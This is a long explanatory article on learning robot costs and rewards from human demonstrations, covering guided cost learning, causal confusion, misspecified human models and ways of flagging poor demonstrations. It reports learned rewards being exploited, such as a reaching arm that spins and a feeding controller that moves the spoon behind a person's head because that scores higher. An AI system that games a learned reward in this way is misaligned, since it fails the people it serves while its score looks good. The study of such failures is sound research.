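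None of these studies measured a robot's energy use while a person guided it, so they don't show how much of this knowledge applies to robots. The case that minimum energy is hard to demonstrate therefore rests on mechanics and on an analogy with human movement. A direct test would be fairly easy. Researchers could ask one group to guide a robot arm through a task with no mention of energy and ask another to use as little energy as possible, then compute the energy from the recorded joint angles and compare both groups with an optimizer. If the instruction made no difference, the demonstrations would contain almost no information about energy. An engineer who can compute energy use could still write it directly into the cost.

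An error in a demonstration should be measured by the extra energy it uses, not by how different the movement looks. In one cycling experiment that McAllister and colleagues describe, the most economical pedalling rate was about half the rate that people preferred, yet pedalling at the preferred rate used only about 5% more energy. The noisily rational model considers only the extra energy, so an error like the cyclists' would mislead a robot much less than one made by the person in the earlier example, who held the load out and used five times the minimum.

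## Why are features learned by neural networks hard to demonstrate?

Engineers can write down a formula for energy and explain its terms. A neural network is also a formula, but it can contain thousands of numbers set by training, and the quantities it computes may not match anything people have words for. How much harder this makes demonstrating depends on whether the network learns its features before the demonstrations or from them.

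### How a network comes to supply the features

An influential early method is guided cost learning. Finn, Levine and Abbeel (2016), in *Guided Cost Learning*, wanted to spare engineers the work of designing features. Their own hand-written cost for putting a plate into a dish rack had produced a motion so aggressive that it cracked a plate. They instead gave a network the pose and velocity of the robot's gripper relative to the target and let it compute the cost at each time step:

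$$c(x_t,u_t)=\lVert A\,y_t+b\rVert^2+w_u\lVert u_t\rVert^2$$

xₜ is the robot's state, uₜ is the list of motor torques, and yₜ is the list of features, which the network's layers compute from the state. In the simulated tasks, yₜ had 20 or 100 entries. Training sets A, b and all the numbers inside the network, between about 3,000 and 16,000 in total. The last term is squared torque, the stand-in for a motor's heat loss discussed earlier. Finn and colleagues set its weight by hand, so the robot didn't learn from the demonstrations how much torque matters.

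Training looks for the numbers that minimize

$$\mathcal{L}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}c(\xi_i)+\log\int e^{-c(\xi)}\,d\xi$$

where ξ₁ to ξ_N are the demonstrations and c(ξ) is the cost added up over a trajectory. This is the noisily rational model with β = 1, rewritten as a quantity to minimize. The first term falls when the demonstrations become cheaper. The second rises when trajectories in general become cheaper, so giving everything a low cost doesn't help. Nobody can compute the integral over all trajectories, so the algorithm estimates it from movements that the robot tries out. It adjusts the network to make the demonstrations cheap relative to those attempts, the robot improves its movements under the new cost, and the cycle repeats.

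A network with thousands of adjustable parameters can fit 25 or 30 demonstrations in a huge number of ways. The usual remedy is to penalize large parameters, but Finn and colleagues explain that this is often not enough for a network, because some parameters affect the cost far more than others. They added penalties for abrupt changes in the cost over time and for increases in the cost during a demonstration.

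The second penalty assumes that people make steady progress towards a goal. This is reasonable for putting a plate in a rack, but not for every feature. In the earlier example of a robot swinging a load around, a person could reduce the holding torque by folding the arm in and unfolding it at the end. The torque would fall and then rise again, so the penalty would discourage a cost that correctly described this change.

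People demonstrated the tasks by guiding a real PR2 robot's arm by hand. The method then placed the plate successfully every time, while an earlier method never did. It also poured almonds into a cup in 84.7% of trials, compared with 10% for the earlier method. A simpler cost without the network's hidden layers never succeeded at pouring, so the extra flexibility was useful. But the researchers found that learning a cost directly from camera pixels was "too underdetermined to succeed". For pouring, they first trained a separate network to extract visual features from the images.

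Later researchers have tried to reduce this ambiguity. Some train the features on other data and then freeze them. Others ask a person to teach each feature separately or ask a language model to propose features. Outside robotics, the reward models that developers use to train chatbots have a similar structure. A language model usually outputs a score for each word in its vocabulary. A reward model instead outputs a single number, according to *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for inspecting reward models. A list of weights converts the network's internal features into that number, much as θ does with Φ.

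### Fixed features: aiming at something without a name

Suppose the network has already learned its features and only the weights on those features are missing. This is closest to the case Bobu and colleagues had in mind in their 2020 paper, since their learner needs a fixed list of features, Φ, before it sees a demonstration. As with hand-written features, the person's movement has to come close to minimizing some weighted sum of the learned features.

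An invented feature shows why this could be difficult. Let h be the cup's height above the table in metres and w the rotation of the wrist in radians, and suppose one unit in the network computes

$$\phi = \max(0,\; 2h + w - 1)$$

When the cup is at a height of 0.5 m and the wrist is at 0.5 radians, φ is 0.5. Lowering the cup by 20 cm reduces φ to 0.1, but if the wrist also turns by 0.4 radians (about 23 degrees) on the way down, φ stays at 0.5. To keep φ low, a person would have to know how much rotation cancels out how much height, and they can't see this from anything in the room. They also can't see the boundary, set by height and rotation together, below which φ is zero and can't go any lower. This unit has only two inputs, while a unit in a later layer can combine dozens of units like it.

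But people don't always have to think about the features. *Model-Based Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Visual Demonstrations* (Das, Bechtle and colleagues, 2020) trained a network on 108 short, unlabeled videos to pick out four keypoints, which are positions in a camera image. It then froze the network and inferred a cost from one video of a person placing a bottle on a shelf. The cost was a weighted sum of squared distances between the keypoints and their positions in the video's final image. The person only had to place the bottle, and two of the three versions of the cost worked well from both of the robot's starting positions.

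Keypoints are an easy case because they are places in an image and their best values are visible in the last frame. An arbitrary unit in a hidden layer has neither property. Even with keypoints, the weights can be ambiguous. In a separate experiment with automatically generated demonstrations, the object moved only sideways, and the learned weights on vertical positions were small. Das and colleagues take this to mean that the method identified a property of the demonstrations. But a person who cared a great deal about keeping the object at that height would have produced the same demonstrations and wanted a large weight.

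Fixed features may also leave out something the person cares about, as a hand-written list can. In that case, no set of weights is correct, and a better demonstrator wouldn't help.

### Joint learning: ruling out the wrong explanations

In guided cost learning, people demonstrate a task, such as placing plates, and a neural network learns the features from those demonstrations. The features don't exist beforehand, so people can't be bad at demonstrating them. People struggle because the demonstrations have to differ from one another in the right ways, and they don't know which ways those are.

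In their 2022 paper on learning features, Bobu and colleagues describe a person who moves a cup around a laptop and always happens to keep the cup upright. The robot could conclude that the person wants to protect the laptop, or that they want the cup upright. To see how the noisily rational model handles this ambiguity, suppose that only four paths exist and that β is high. The learner starts with three equally probable explanations.

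| Path | Chance if only the laptop matters | Chance if only uprightness matters | Chance if both matter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Around the laptop, upright | 50% | 50% | almost 100% |
| Around the laptop, tilted | 50% | almost 0% | almost 0% |
| Over the laptop, upright | almost 0% | 50% | almost 0% |
| Over the laptop, tilted | almost 0% | almost 0% | almost 0% |

Each trip around the laptop with the cup upright doubles the odds of "both" relative to either of the other explanations. After five such trips, "both" is ahead by 32 to 1, even if the person cares only about the laptop. More such demonstrations make the learner more confident in the wrong answer. One trip around the laptop with the cup tilted would nearly rule out "both", but people carrying coffee have no reason to tilt it, and the person doesn't know that the learner needs to see this.

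With a hand-written list of features, an engineer can at least check which ones always vary together. A network that works from the raw state can construct far more alternative features. *Adaptive Language-Guided Abstraction from Contrastive Explanations* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes each moment of a similar, simulated cup-carrying task with 97 numbers, including the positions and rotations of all the robot's joints. If the laptop stays in one place throughout the demonstrations, "avoid the laptop" and "avoid this spot above the table" fit them equally well.

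Peng and colleagues tested this by moving the goal or the relevant object after training. They scored trajectories from 0 for the worst possible to 1 for the best. When the laptop moved, a reward learned directly from the full state scored 0.38 on avoiding it, the same as choosing a trajectory at random. When the goal moved, it scored 0.35 on keeping the cup upright, against 0.36 for random choice. Their own method, which uses features proposed by a language model, scored 0.93 on the moved laptop. The full-state reward was a baseline in a paper promoting an alternative, so a more carefully tuned version might do better.

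Several rewards can fit the same data even without a neural network. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025) works through a toy problem in which a reward is just three numbers, the values someone places on three items. Picking an arbitrary reward that fits the data could lead to a worst-case prediction error of about 1.64, twice the 0.82 from a reward designed to be safe across all the rewards that fit. A neural network can fit the data in many more ways, and its designers usually can't list them.

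### A learned reward can pass its tests and still fail

Many rewards fit the same data, so a high score on held-out data may reveal little about how a robot will behave. Tien, He and colleagues (2022) studied this problem systematically in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*. Causal confusion means relying on something that merely accompanies what matters. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) describes a familiar example from a video game. The coin is always on the right during training, so the player program learns to run right instead of getting the coin.

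Tien and colleagues used computer-generated comparisons instead of demonstrations. They trained an expert controller on a known true reward, then mixed in varying amounts of random action to produce both good and bad trajectories. The true reward determined which trajectory in each pair was better. A network with two hidden layers learned a reward from these comparisons, and a new controller learned to maximize that learned reward. The three main tasks were reaching a target with a two-joint arm, feeding a person with a spoon, and scratching an itch.

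| | Reaching | Feeding | Scratching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on new comparisons, largest dataset | 96.6% | 97.6% | 92.8% |
| Success after learning from 780 comparisons | 4.0% | 5.7% | 0.0% |
| Success after learning from 7,140 comparisons | 5.3% | 43.7% | 0.3% |
| Success after learning from 52,326 comparisons | 10.0% | 60.3% | 1.3% |
| Success when trained on the true reward | 82.7% | 99.0% | 97.0% |

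The networks predicted very accurately which of two unseen trajectories was better, but the behaviour they rewarded most was often useless. The reaching arm folded up and spun, because high speed correlated with slightly higher reward in the training data. In the feeding task, nearly all trajectories approached the mouth from the front. The network rewarded the signed difference between spoon and mouth instead of the distance, so moving the spoon past the mouth and behind the person's head scored higher than feeding them.

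The controller spun because the learned reward was wrong, not because the search failed to optimize it. For reaching, the spinning controller averaged 45.0 under the learned reward, while the controller trained on the true reward averaged only 3.4.

This study is indirect evidence about demonstrations. Its learning task was easier in one way, because the answers contained no human error and the data included plenty of bad behaviour to contrast with the good. But it was harder in another, because the reward was final before the controller began to exploit it. Guided cost learning instead updates the cost using the robot's own attempts. If the robot moved the spoon behind someone's head, that attempt would enter the second term of the loss, and the next update would tend to raise the attempt's cost.

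That correction covers only the situations in which the robot practises. In almond pouring, the robot reached the 84.7% success rate by continuing to learn the cost while it practised with the cup in its new position. When Finn and colleagues reused a finished cost for a new position, success fell to 34%. They conclude that for complex skills, the learned costs tend to explain the demonstrations only locally.

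### Would more data or a larger network solve this?

More data clearly helped with feeding but barely helped with the other two tasks. The 52,326 comparisons are all the possible pairs of only 324 trajectories from the same source, so they are less varied than they might seem. A hundred times more data of this kind still contains few examples of a spoon behind someone's head. When Tien and colleagues simulated a person who answered just under 3% of the comparisons wrong, the larger dataset even appeared to make the results worse.

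Data did help in the simulated running task HalfCheetah, where the learned reward more or less agreed with the true one after 7,140 or more comparisons. The true reward there depends almost entirely on forward speed, which was already one of the network's inputs. The scratching task, by contrast, requires a combination of contact, movement and limited force, which the network failed to learn even though it had all the necessary information. Adding a single input that indicated whether a scratch had just happened improved performance drastically.

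Larger networks did not reliably help either. Results improved steadily with network size only for the feeding task with the largest dataset. One comparison used a measure of distance from the true reward, on which zero means that two rewards are equivalent. On the states in the training data, the reward learned by a larger network was slightly closer to the true reward than the one learned by a smaller network (0.210 against 0.233). On the states that the new controller visited, it was further away (0.707 against 0.598).

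These networks were small, with at most a few hundred units per layer. The two reward models that *reward-lens* examines have about 8 billion parameters and build on networks already trained on enormous amounts of text. The 2022 results can't rule out the possibility that such a network might already contain a feature for "distance from the mouth" and be less likely to rely on a signed difference.

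*Features as Rewards* (2026), which trains language models to make factually correct claims, still calls this ambiguity the "central difficulty" of learning a flexible reward from limited data. It makes the learned part less flexible by taking features from an already trained network and fitting only a probe, a small model that detects one concept in them. This reduces the number of possible explanations and turns joint learning back into a problem with fixed features. The probe learns from labelled examples, so nobody has to demonstrate the features. A robot that inferred its weights from demonstrations would need people's movements to provide information about features they have never heard of.

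### Can people find out what a learned feature measures?

If people could learn what a network's features mean, they might be able to target them in their demonstrations. Tien and colleagues examined their small networks with saliency maps, a technique they borrowed from *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020). The maps show how much the reward would change if each input changed slightly. They revealed the signed-distance error in the feeding task, but the researchers knew the true reward and had already seen the robot misbehave.

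To find features in large reward models, researchers often use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that splits the model's internal activity into many features, few of which are active at once. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) reports that there are too many features to interpret by hand, so a language model labels each one from the texts that activate it. Some labels sound clear, such as the one for a feature that responds to ethical considerations like privacy and respect, but others are vague. *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound* (2026) describes a feature that responds to words like "think", "formula" and "remember" but also to common function words. The paper calls this interpretation suggestive and doesn't claim that the features it labels cause the model's reasoning.

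Even an accurate label of this type would only partly help a demonstrator, because it describes what makes a feature high at one moment, and the demonstrator needs to know which whole movement gives the best total. For example, people know what "close to the table" means, but most still lowered the cup too gradually.

Other methods explain the reward as a whole instead of its individual features. *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability* (Jenner and Gleave, 2022) converts a learned reward into a simpler, equivalent one, and reports that the result is often much easier to understand. *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories* (2024) shows a trajectory next to an altered version that earns a different reward. This is closer to what a demonstrator needs, because it shows which changes to a movement matter. The explanations were informative but did not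 lead to a perfect understanding of the reward, and the paper leaves a study with human users to future work.

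## How does a poor demonstration distort the learned cost?

When a demonstration doesn't minimize the true cost, the learner must still fit it using only the weights on its list. If someone wants the cup kept low but lowers it gradually, weights that reward gradual movement may fit the demonstration better than the true weights. How far this shifts the learner's belief depends on the numbers, so it helps to work through an example small enough to check by hand.

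### A toy case

This is a toy case with invented numbers. A cup starts 10 units above a table and has to reach it within five steps. Only three paths exist:

| Path | Height at each time point | Summed height | Summed squared steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop | 10, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 10 | 100 |
| Middle | 10, 5, 2, 1, 0, 0 | 18 | 36 |
| Gradual | 10, 8, 6, 4, 2, 0 | 30 | 20 |

Summed height represents the table feature, and summed squared steps represent efficiency. The learner compares three candidates: only height counts, only steps count, or both count with a weight of 0.707 each, so that the weight vector has length one. Each candidate starts with a probability of one third, and β is 0.1.

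For a person who cares only about height, the gradual path costs 30, so the noisily rational model gives it a relative probability of exp(−0.1 × 30), or 0.050. The drop gets exp(−1) = 0.368 and the middle path exp(−1.8) = 0.165. Dividing by their total turns these into actual probabilities, and the same calculation works for the other candidates:

| What the person cares about | Drop | Middle | Gradual |
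|---|---|---|---|
| Height only | 63% | 28% | 9% |
| Steps only | 0.03% | 17% | 83% |
| Both | 0.8% | 43% | 57% |

Now a person who cares only about height descends gradually. Because the candidates started out equally probable, the new belief in each one is its entry in the last column divided by the column's total. For "height only", that is 0.085 / (0.085 + 0.832 + 0.566), or about 6%. Further demonstrations multiply in the same way:

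| Demonstrations | Height only | Steps only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| One gradual | 6% | 56% | 38% |
| Two gradual | 1% | 68% | 31% |
| One gradual, one drop | 92% | 0.4% | 8% |
| Two gradual, one drop | 62% | 3% | 35% |
| Three gradual, one drop | 19% | 8% | 73% |

After one gradual demonstration, the most probable weights leave out height, the only thing the person cared about. A second gradual demonstration makes this worse. But if the second demonstration is a drop, the learner recovers almost completely, because somebody who dislikes large steps would be very unlikely to demonstrate a drop. A drop is 78 times more probable under "height only" than under "both", while a gradual descent is less than 7 times more probable under "both" than under "height only".

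Changing β affects only how fast the learner goes wrong. After one gradual demonstration, the probability of "height only" is 27% with β = 0.01 and about one in a billion with β = 1. For every β above zero, the gradual path fits "steps only" best and "height only" worst, so enough gradual demonstrations will always lead this learner to the wrong weights.

### Random errors and shared errors

Gradual descents don't distort the learned cost if they are as rare as the noisily rational model predicts. Among 100 people who care only about height, it predicts that about 63 will drop the cup, 28 will take the middle path and 9 will descend gradually. The drops would far outweigh the other demonstrations, so the learner would be practically certain of "height only".

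If everybody descends gradually, there are no other demonstrations to outweigh the error. Five gradual descents favour "steps only" over "height only" by nearly 90,000 to 1, because the learner treats each one as independent evidence about what people want, although all five reflect the same habit. The learner therefore treats an error that everyone shares as a preference, whereas varied errors can cancel out or be outweighed.

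The shared error doesn't have to be large either. If everyone takes the middle path, which is much closer to the best one, ten demonstrations favour "both" over "height only" by about 59 to 1.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, cite earlier work that also found that assuming noisy rationality can fail because people depart from rationality systematically, so "repeated suboptimal actions throw off the inference". Real groups of demonstrators will usually fall between the two extremes, where a single exception can matter a great deal.

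### The wrong weight in a new setting

The mistake is easy to miss if the robot only repeats the demonstrated task. A robot that minimizes squared steps will lower the cup two units at a time, exactly as people did, so anyone who accepted the demonstrations would have no reason to object to the robot's motion.

Suppose the robot now has to carry the cup from one shelf to another, both 10 units above the table, again in five steps. With the correct weights, it would lower the cup to the table at once, keep it there and raise it at the end, for a summed height of 20. With "steps only", any change in height adds cost, so the robot would carry the cup straight across at a height of 10, which the person wanted to avoid. The summed height would be 60. Each additional time point would add 10 to this total but nothing to the total for the correct path.

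Keeping some belief in the other candidates barely helps. Bobu and colleagues suggest that a robot could choose the trajectory with the lowest expected cost, averaged over its beliefs about the weights. After one gradual demonstration, the averaged weight on steps is about two and a half times the weight on height, and the best path between the shelves dips by only about 0.6 units. Even a robot certain of "both" would dip by only 1.5 units.

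The damage from a poor demonstration depends on where the robot uses the learned cost, which the learner may not know in advance. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) point out in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* that some environments amplify small differences between the learned and true rewards. They conclude that no one can bound how much worse a robot will perform without knowing something about the new environment, and they study the error in the weights instead.

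### When does the best behaviour survive?

The toy case has only three paths and three candidates, so it can't show how general the problem is. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) works out exactly which errors a learner can tolerate under idealized conditions. The paper assumes finitely many states and actions and unlimited data, so the learner knows how often the person takes each action in each state. It allows any reward function, not only weighted sums of a few features.

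Skalse and Abate's version of the noisily rational model, which they call Boltzmann-rational, applies to single actions instead of whole trajectories. In this model, a person is more likely to take actions that lead to more reward in the long run. They prove that a learner using it recovers a reward with the right optimal behaviour if, in every state, the truly best actions are the ones the person takes most often, but the guarantee doesn't hold otherwise.

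In the model, a better action is always more probable, so a learner that fits the behaviour exactly must infer that the most common action is the best one. The learner can therefore still identify the best action when people make random errors, even if they are more careless in some states than in others, as long as the right action stays the most common.

Gradual descent violates the condition at the first step, where the best action for somebody who cares only about height is to drop the cup, but the most common action is to lower it slightly. The theorem covers this kind of error, although it isn't stated in terms of unintuitive features. It also assumes unlimited data, so more demonstrations of gradual descent would only reinforce the wrong conclusion.

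The toy learner doesn't follow this rule exactly. After two gradual descents and one drop, it still gives "height only" 62%, even though gradual descent is the most common choice. None of its three candidates can reproduce a mix of two-thirds gradual descents and one-third drops, so it favors the one that fits best. A short list of candidates can protect a learner in this way if it includes the true weights, as it did with the pooled table demonstrations.

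Skalse and Abate also considered a stricter goal, in which the learned reward must correctly rank every possible way of behaving, not just identify the best one. The noisily rational model meets this goal only if nothing but its value of β is wrong. The older model, which assumes that people behave perfectly, fails to meet even the weaker goal if it is wrong in any way.

### How much damage can a small error do?

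These results only cover whether a learned reward is right or wrong. Engineers also want to know whether a slightly wrong model of people produces only a slightly wrong reward, and the two main papers seem to disagree on this.

Hong and colleagues give a pessimistic result and an optimistic one. They prove the pessimistic one for continuous actions. Given any dataset and any assumed model of people, there could be a demonstrator who differs arbitrarily little from the model in every state and whose most likely actions are exactly those in the dataset, but for whom the squared error in the learned weights is more than half the largest possible.

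Their construction is very artificial, as they say themselves. In their example, the demonstrator behaves just as the model expects unless the demonstrator's true weight is below 0.001. Below that, the relative probability of actions in a tiny range around the one the learner happened to see is multiplied by a billion. People's errors aren't targeted at a particular dataset, so the example has little bearing on real demonstrations, such as lowering a cup.

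For the optimistic result, Hong and colleagues assume that a single set of weights fits the data best. They also assume that the logarithm of each action's probability is a sufficiently curved, single-peaked function of the weights, a property called strong log-concavity. Roughly, if raising a weight has made an action less attractive, raising it further must not make the action attractive again. They then prove that

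$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert\tilde\theta-\theta^*\rVert^2 \;\le\; \frac{2}{c}\;\mathbb{E}_{s}\!\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\!\left(\pi^*(\cdot\mid s;\theta^*)\,\Vert\,\tilde\pi(\cdot\mid s;\theta^*)\right)\right]$$

The left side is the expected squared difference between the learned weights θ̃ and the true weights θ*. On the right, π* gives the person's actual action probabilities in state s, and π̃ gives the probabilities the model assigns to a person with the same weights. D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart the two are and is zero if they match. The constant c measures the curvature. The bound is proportional to the error in the model of people.

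This is good news only when the model is nearly right. In the toy case, suppose people who care only about height chose the three paths 60%, 30% and 10% of the time instead of 63%, 28% and 9%. The divergence would be about 0.0024. If they always descended gradually, it would be about 2.5, roughly a thousand times larger. The theorem therefore allows a large error in the learned weights when people share a habit to which the model assigns a low probability. Somebody who descended gradually regardless of their weights would also violate the log-concavity assumption.

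Hong and colleagues tested their prediction with simulated biases and with real people. In small grid worlds, they simulated demonstrators who underestimated how often their moves would go astray or cared too much about immediate rewards. In a continuous version of the video game Lunar Lander, they simulated demonstrators who misjudged the effect of engine power or were still learning to play. In each case, the error in the learned reward grew with the error in the model of the demonstrator, without sudden jumps.

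Their experiment with people comes closest to the problem of unintuitive features. Ten people played Lunar Lander with simplified controls, and the researchers trained a program to imitate them. The players generally failed to account for gravity and crashed before moving far enough sideways, especially when the landing pad was off to one side. They erred in the same direction because they found the physics hard to judge. The learner had to infer the landing pad's position, and its estimate became more accurate as the researchers made its model of people more like the imitation program.

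The result shows that a better model of people helps, but not that the noisily rational model is good enough, because the learner did worst when it assumed near-optimal players. The researchers could move the model smoothly towards the truth by blending in a copy of the players' behaviour, which a robot's designer won't normally have. The learner also had only one number to learn, for a goal that the players could see on the screen.

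Skalse and Abate (2024) reached a much more pessimistic conclusion in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*. They object to measuring error by the distance between weights, because two rewards can be numerically close and still rank all behaviour in opposite orders. Their own measure is 0 when two rewards rank all behaviour identically and can reach 1. By this measure, they find that nearly right observed behaviour doesn't guarantee a small error in the learned reward under any model in which behaviour changes smoothly with the reward, including the noisily rational model.

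This can happen when preferences are weak. Suppose going left is worth 0.01 more than going right. With β = 1, the noisily rational model predicts that the person goes left 50.25% of the time. If going right is worth 0.01 more instead, it predicts 49.75%. A change of half a percentage point in the data would therefore reverse the learned preference. The two rewards are almost the same by the measure that Hong and colleagues use, but as far apart as possible by Skalse and Abate's measure.

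Skalse and Abate also show that even the slightest mistake about a person's discount rate (how much less they value later rewards) can produce an error of 0.5 or more, and they consider the learned and true rewards nearly unrelated at 0.5. In their earlier paper, they had expected a nearly correct discount rate to lead to nearly correct optimal behaviour.

The proof relies on rewards with large parts that cancel out. For example, suppose a reward adds a bonus for entering a state and subtracts a penalty for leaving it, set so that the two cancel at a discount rate γ₁. A learner that assumes γ₁ can't detect this pair from behaviour. If the true discount rate is γ₂, a fraction (γ₁ − γ₂) of the bonus is left over. With a difference of 0.001 and a bonus of a million, the remainder is 1,000, which could outweigh the rest of the reward.

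The same holds for mistakes about the environment's dynamics (how actions change the state). Hong and colleagues prove that an error in a person's beliefs about the dynamics leads to at most a proportional error in the model of their behaviour, and so in the learned weights. This is compatible with Skalse and Abate's result because the proof assumes a unique best fit, which excludes the cancelling rewards they use. The guarantee can also be very loose. With four actions, rewards of up to 1 and a discount rate of 0.99, the bound multiplies the error in beliefs by 80,000, before the additional factor of 2/c.

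The pessimistic theorems are less worrying for the toy learner and the one in the 2020 study. Both learners restrict the weights to length one and use a handful of fixed features, so they can't represent very weak preferences or huge bonuses that cancel out. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that restricting the possible rewards may avoid some of their negative results, provided the true reward is still among them. The theorems are more worrying for a neural network that computes a reward from the raw state, because it has no such restriction.

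In the height example, however, the reward error is large because the error in the model of people is large, so we don't need either paper's worst case to explain it. To rule out this kind of failure, a designer would need to know that people rarely share big mistakes about the feature, and nobody has measured this for energy or learned features.

### Can the learner work out how people err?

Armstrong and Mindermann show that a learner can't replace a fixed model of people by inferring their errors and weights together from behaviour alone. They describe a person as a reward function plus a planner, the process that turns the reward into behaviour, including all biases and mistakes. They assume the learner already knows exactly what the person will do in every state, so more data couldn't help.

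Even then, any reward can explain the behaviour, given a suitable assumption about how the person plans. The gradual descent fits somebody who wants smooth movement and plans well. It also fits somebody who wants the cup low but lowers it too late, or somebody who wants it high but is very bad at keeping it there. Armstrong and Mindermann add that whatever the robot does, its loss is at least half the worst possible under some reward that it can't rule out.

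Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest explanation doesn't resolve this ambiguity either. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. A person who wants something and pursues it sensibly takes almost as much code to describe as one who wants the opposite and does everything backwards, since the second description only adds two minus signs. Some of the shortest descriptions are useless, such as that the person wants nothing and just happens to behave this way, or that they want to perform exactly the actions they perform.

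The claim about minus signs has a short proof, given a reasonable programming language. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that a realistic description of human biases must be longer than the useless ones, and they support this with qualitative arguments. For example, people disagree about what counts as rational, and centuries of work haven't produced a simple theory of it.

Their result applies to the gradual descent because it applies to every possible error. But it assumes that the learner has no outside information, which is rarely true. Armstrong and Mindermann call this missing information normative assumptions, and note that people must share some because they often agree about each other's mistakes. In the table task, the researchers knew what instruction they had given, but the robot had only the movements to learn from.

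The review *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* reports a similar conclusion from economics, that behaviour doesn't determine a person's reward, discount rate and beliefs all at once without further restrictions. Beliefs are easier to recover when researchers can treat the reward as known, as with a tennis server who gets 1 for winning the game and 0 for losing. A researcher who tells people which feature to demonstrate could likewise treat the reward as known and study how they err.

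*Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) extends the problem to comparisons, where people may choose by default instead of thinking about the options. Suppose 80% of people choose the gradual path over the drop. They might value the gradual path more and have a slight default towards it, or value the drop more but have a strong default towards the gradual path. Both explanations fit the data equally well. The paper proves that for any candidate reward, some set of defaults fits the data perfectly, and that neither more answers of the same type nor a larger reward model can show which reward is correct. The proof is about comparisons, but in demonstrations, a habit of moving smoothly could hide a preference in the same way.

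*From Observation to Intervention* (2026) treats whether a bias can be identified from behaviour at all as a more basic question than how to correct for it. The paper adapts techniques for tampering with rewards into diagnostic tools, so that it has evidence beyond what people do when left alone. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) concludes from Armstrong and Mindermann's result that a designer must either assume a model of how people behave or learn one from additional data.

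### Errors that change over time or follow people around

Other recent theory studies particular types of error. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) considers a demonstrator who is still learning the task, and whose average shortfall from the best possible behaviour shrinks to zero over time. In general, a system that learns from these demonstrations can recover only which action the person prefers in each state, not how they rank the others. If the person also follows a noisily rational model while learning, the paper bounds the error in the inferred reward, and the bound depends on how often the person visits each state.

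This describes someone who improves with practice, which suggests that people may get better at demonstrating features when they can get feedback on them. The description doesn't fit the table task, where participants got no feedback on their scores.

*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examines a person whose behaviour fits a reward close to the true one in every environment they might face. Such a person may be slightly mistaken about the goal, or more or less random than the learner assumes, because a wrong β has the same effect as rescaling the reward. The person's resulting loss then grows at most with the square of the mismatch, so the bound is 25 times smaller when β is wrong by 10% than when it is wrong by 50%.

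Under this assumption, a learner that recovers the nearby reward will do about as well in a new environment as the person would have done there. This is reassuring if people carry the same slightly wrong goal everywhere, but the people who lowered the cup gradually may not. If they really wanted small steps, they would carry the cup straight across between the two shelves at a height of 10, and the robot would be right to do the same. If they wanted the cup low and merely came down too slowly, they would probably still dip towards the table. "Steps only" would then fit their demonstrations from the first task but predict the wrong behaviour in the second.

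## Can the learner detect or allow for poor demonstrations?

The toy learner treated every gradual descent as evidence because its β was fixed. A learner can instead estimate β along with the weights, and treat a low estimate as a sign that it can't explain what the person is doing. This is the central idea of the 2020 method by Bobu and colleagues. They designed it mainly to catch features missing from the learner's list, but a person who demonstrates a listed feature badly can also produce a low estimate.

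### Low confidence as a warning

The learner applies Bayes' rule to a joint belief b(θ, β), which covers every pairing of weights and confidence:

$$b'(\theta,\beta)\;\propto\;P(\xi\mid\theta,\beta)\;b(\theta,\beta)$$

A pair with a high β predicts that the person will stay close to the best trajectory for that θ. If the demonstration is far from the best trajectory for every θ, all the high-β pairs predict it badly, so probability shifts to low values of β. The learner raises a warning if

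$$\arg\max_{\beta}\; b'(\beta\mid\theta)<\varepsilon\quad\text{for every }\theta$$

The learner gives the warning only if the most probable β is below a threshold ε for every set of weights θ the person might have. If β is high for even one θ, those weights explain the demonstration, so there is no warning. Bobu and colleagues suggest using a few simulated trajectories to set ε.

They also suggest that a robot working jointly with a person, for example to carry an object, could then stop and ask for clarification. If the robot is doing a task alone and receives an occasional push it can't explain, it could ignore the push and carry on.

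A robot can also learn less from poor demonstrations without an explicit rule, because a demonstration hardly changes its belief about the weights when β is low. When planning, the robot can also multiply each candidate's cost by that candidate's β to prioritize the parts of the task it is most certain about.

The researchers tested the warning with the same 12 people who gave the laptop and table demonstrations. They asked participants to keep the robot's hand away from their bodies, to avoid spilling coffee on their clothes. The learner's list of features still included only efficiency, table and laptop. For the single demonstration that Bobu and colleagues plot, low values of β were the most probable under all 19 candidate weights. With all 12 demonstrations, the learner's belief moved even further towards the lowest values, so more data strengthened the warning instead of making the learner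 more certain of wrong weights.

A second test was less reassuring. Participants got the same instruction but were in a different position, so some paths around their body also went well clear of the laptop. From one such path, the learner inferred with high confidence that the participant cared only about the laptop. Other participants took the shortest route that avoided their body, and the learner's confidence was low for the plotted example of these. When the learner used all 12 demonstrations, its confidence was still low overall, though it slightly favored the laptop.

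The participants who ignored the laptop therefore kept the learner from drawing a wrong conclusion. If all 12 had happened to swing wide of the laptop, the learner would probably have learned to protect it and given no warning. A robot that learns from one person in one kitchen may well get demonstrations that all take a similar path.

### Detecting a missing feature from a push

Bobu and colleagues adapted the method to corrections, in which a person pushes the robot while it carries out its plan. The robot has to respond within moments, so it doesn't have time to compute a belief over every pair of θ and β. Instead, it first estimates β from how efficient the push was.

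The robot starts with its planned trajectory and bends it in the direction of the push. It computes the feature totals of the bent trajectory, then searches for the smallest push that would have produced the same totals. If u is the actual push and u* the smallest one, the estimate is

$$\hat\beta=\frac{k}{2\lambda\left(\lVert u\rVert^2-\lVert u^*\rVert^2\right)}$$

where k is the number of dimensions of the push and λ says how much people are assumed to dislike effort.

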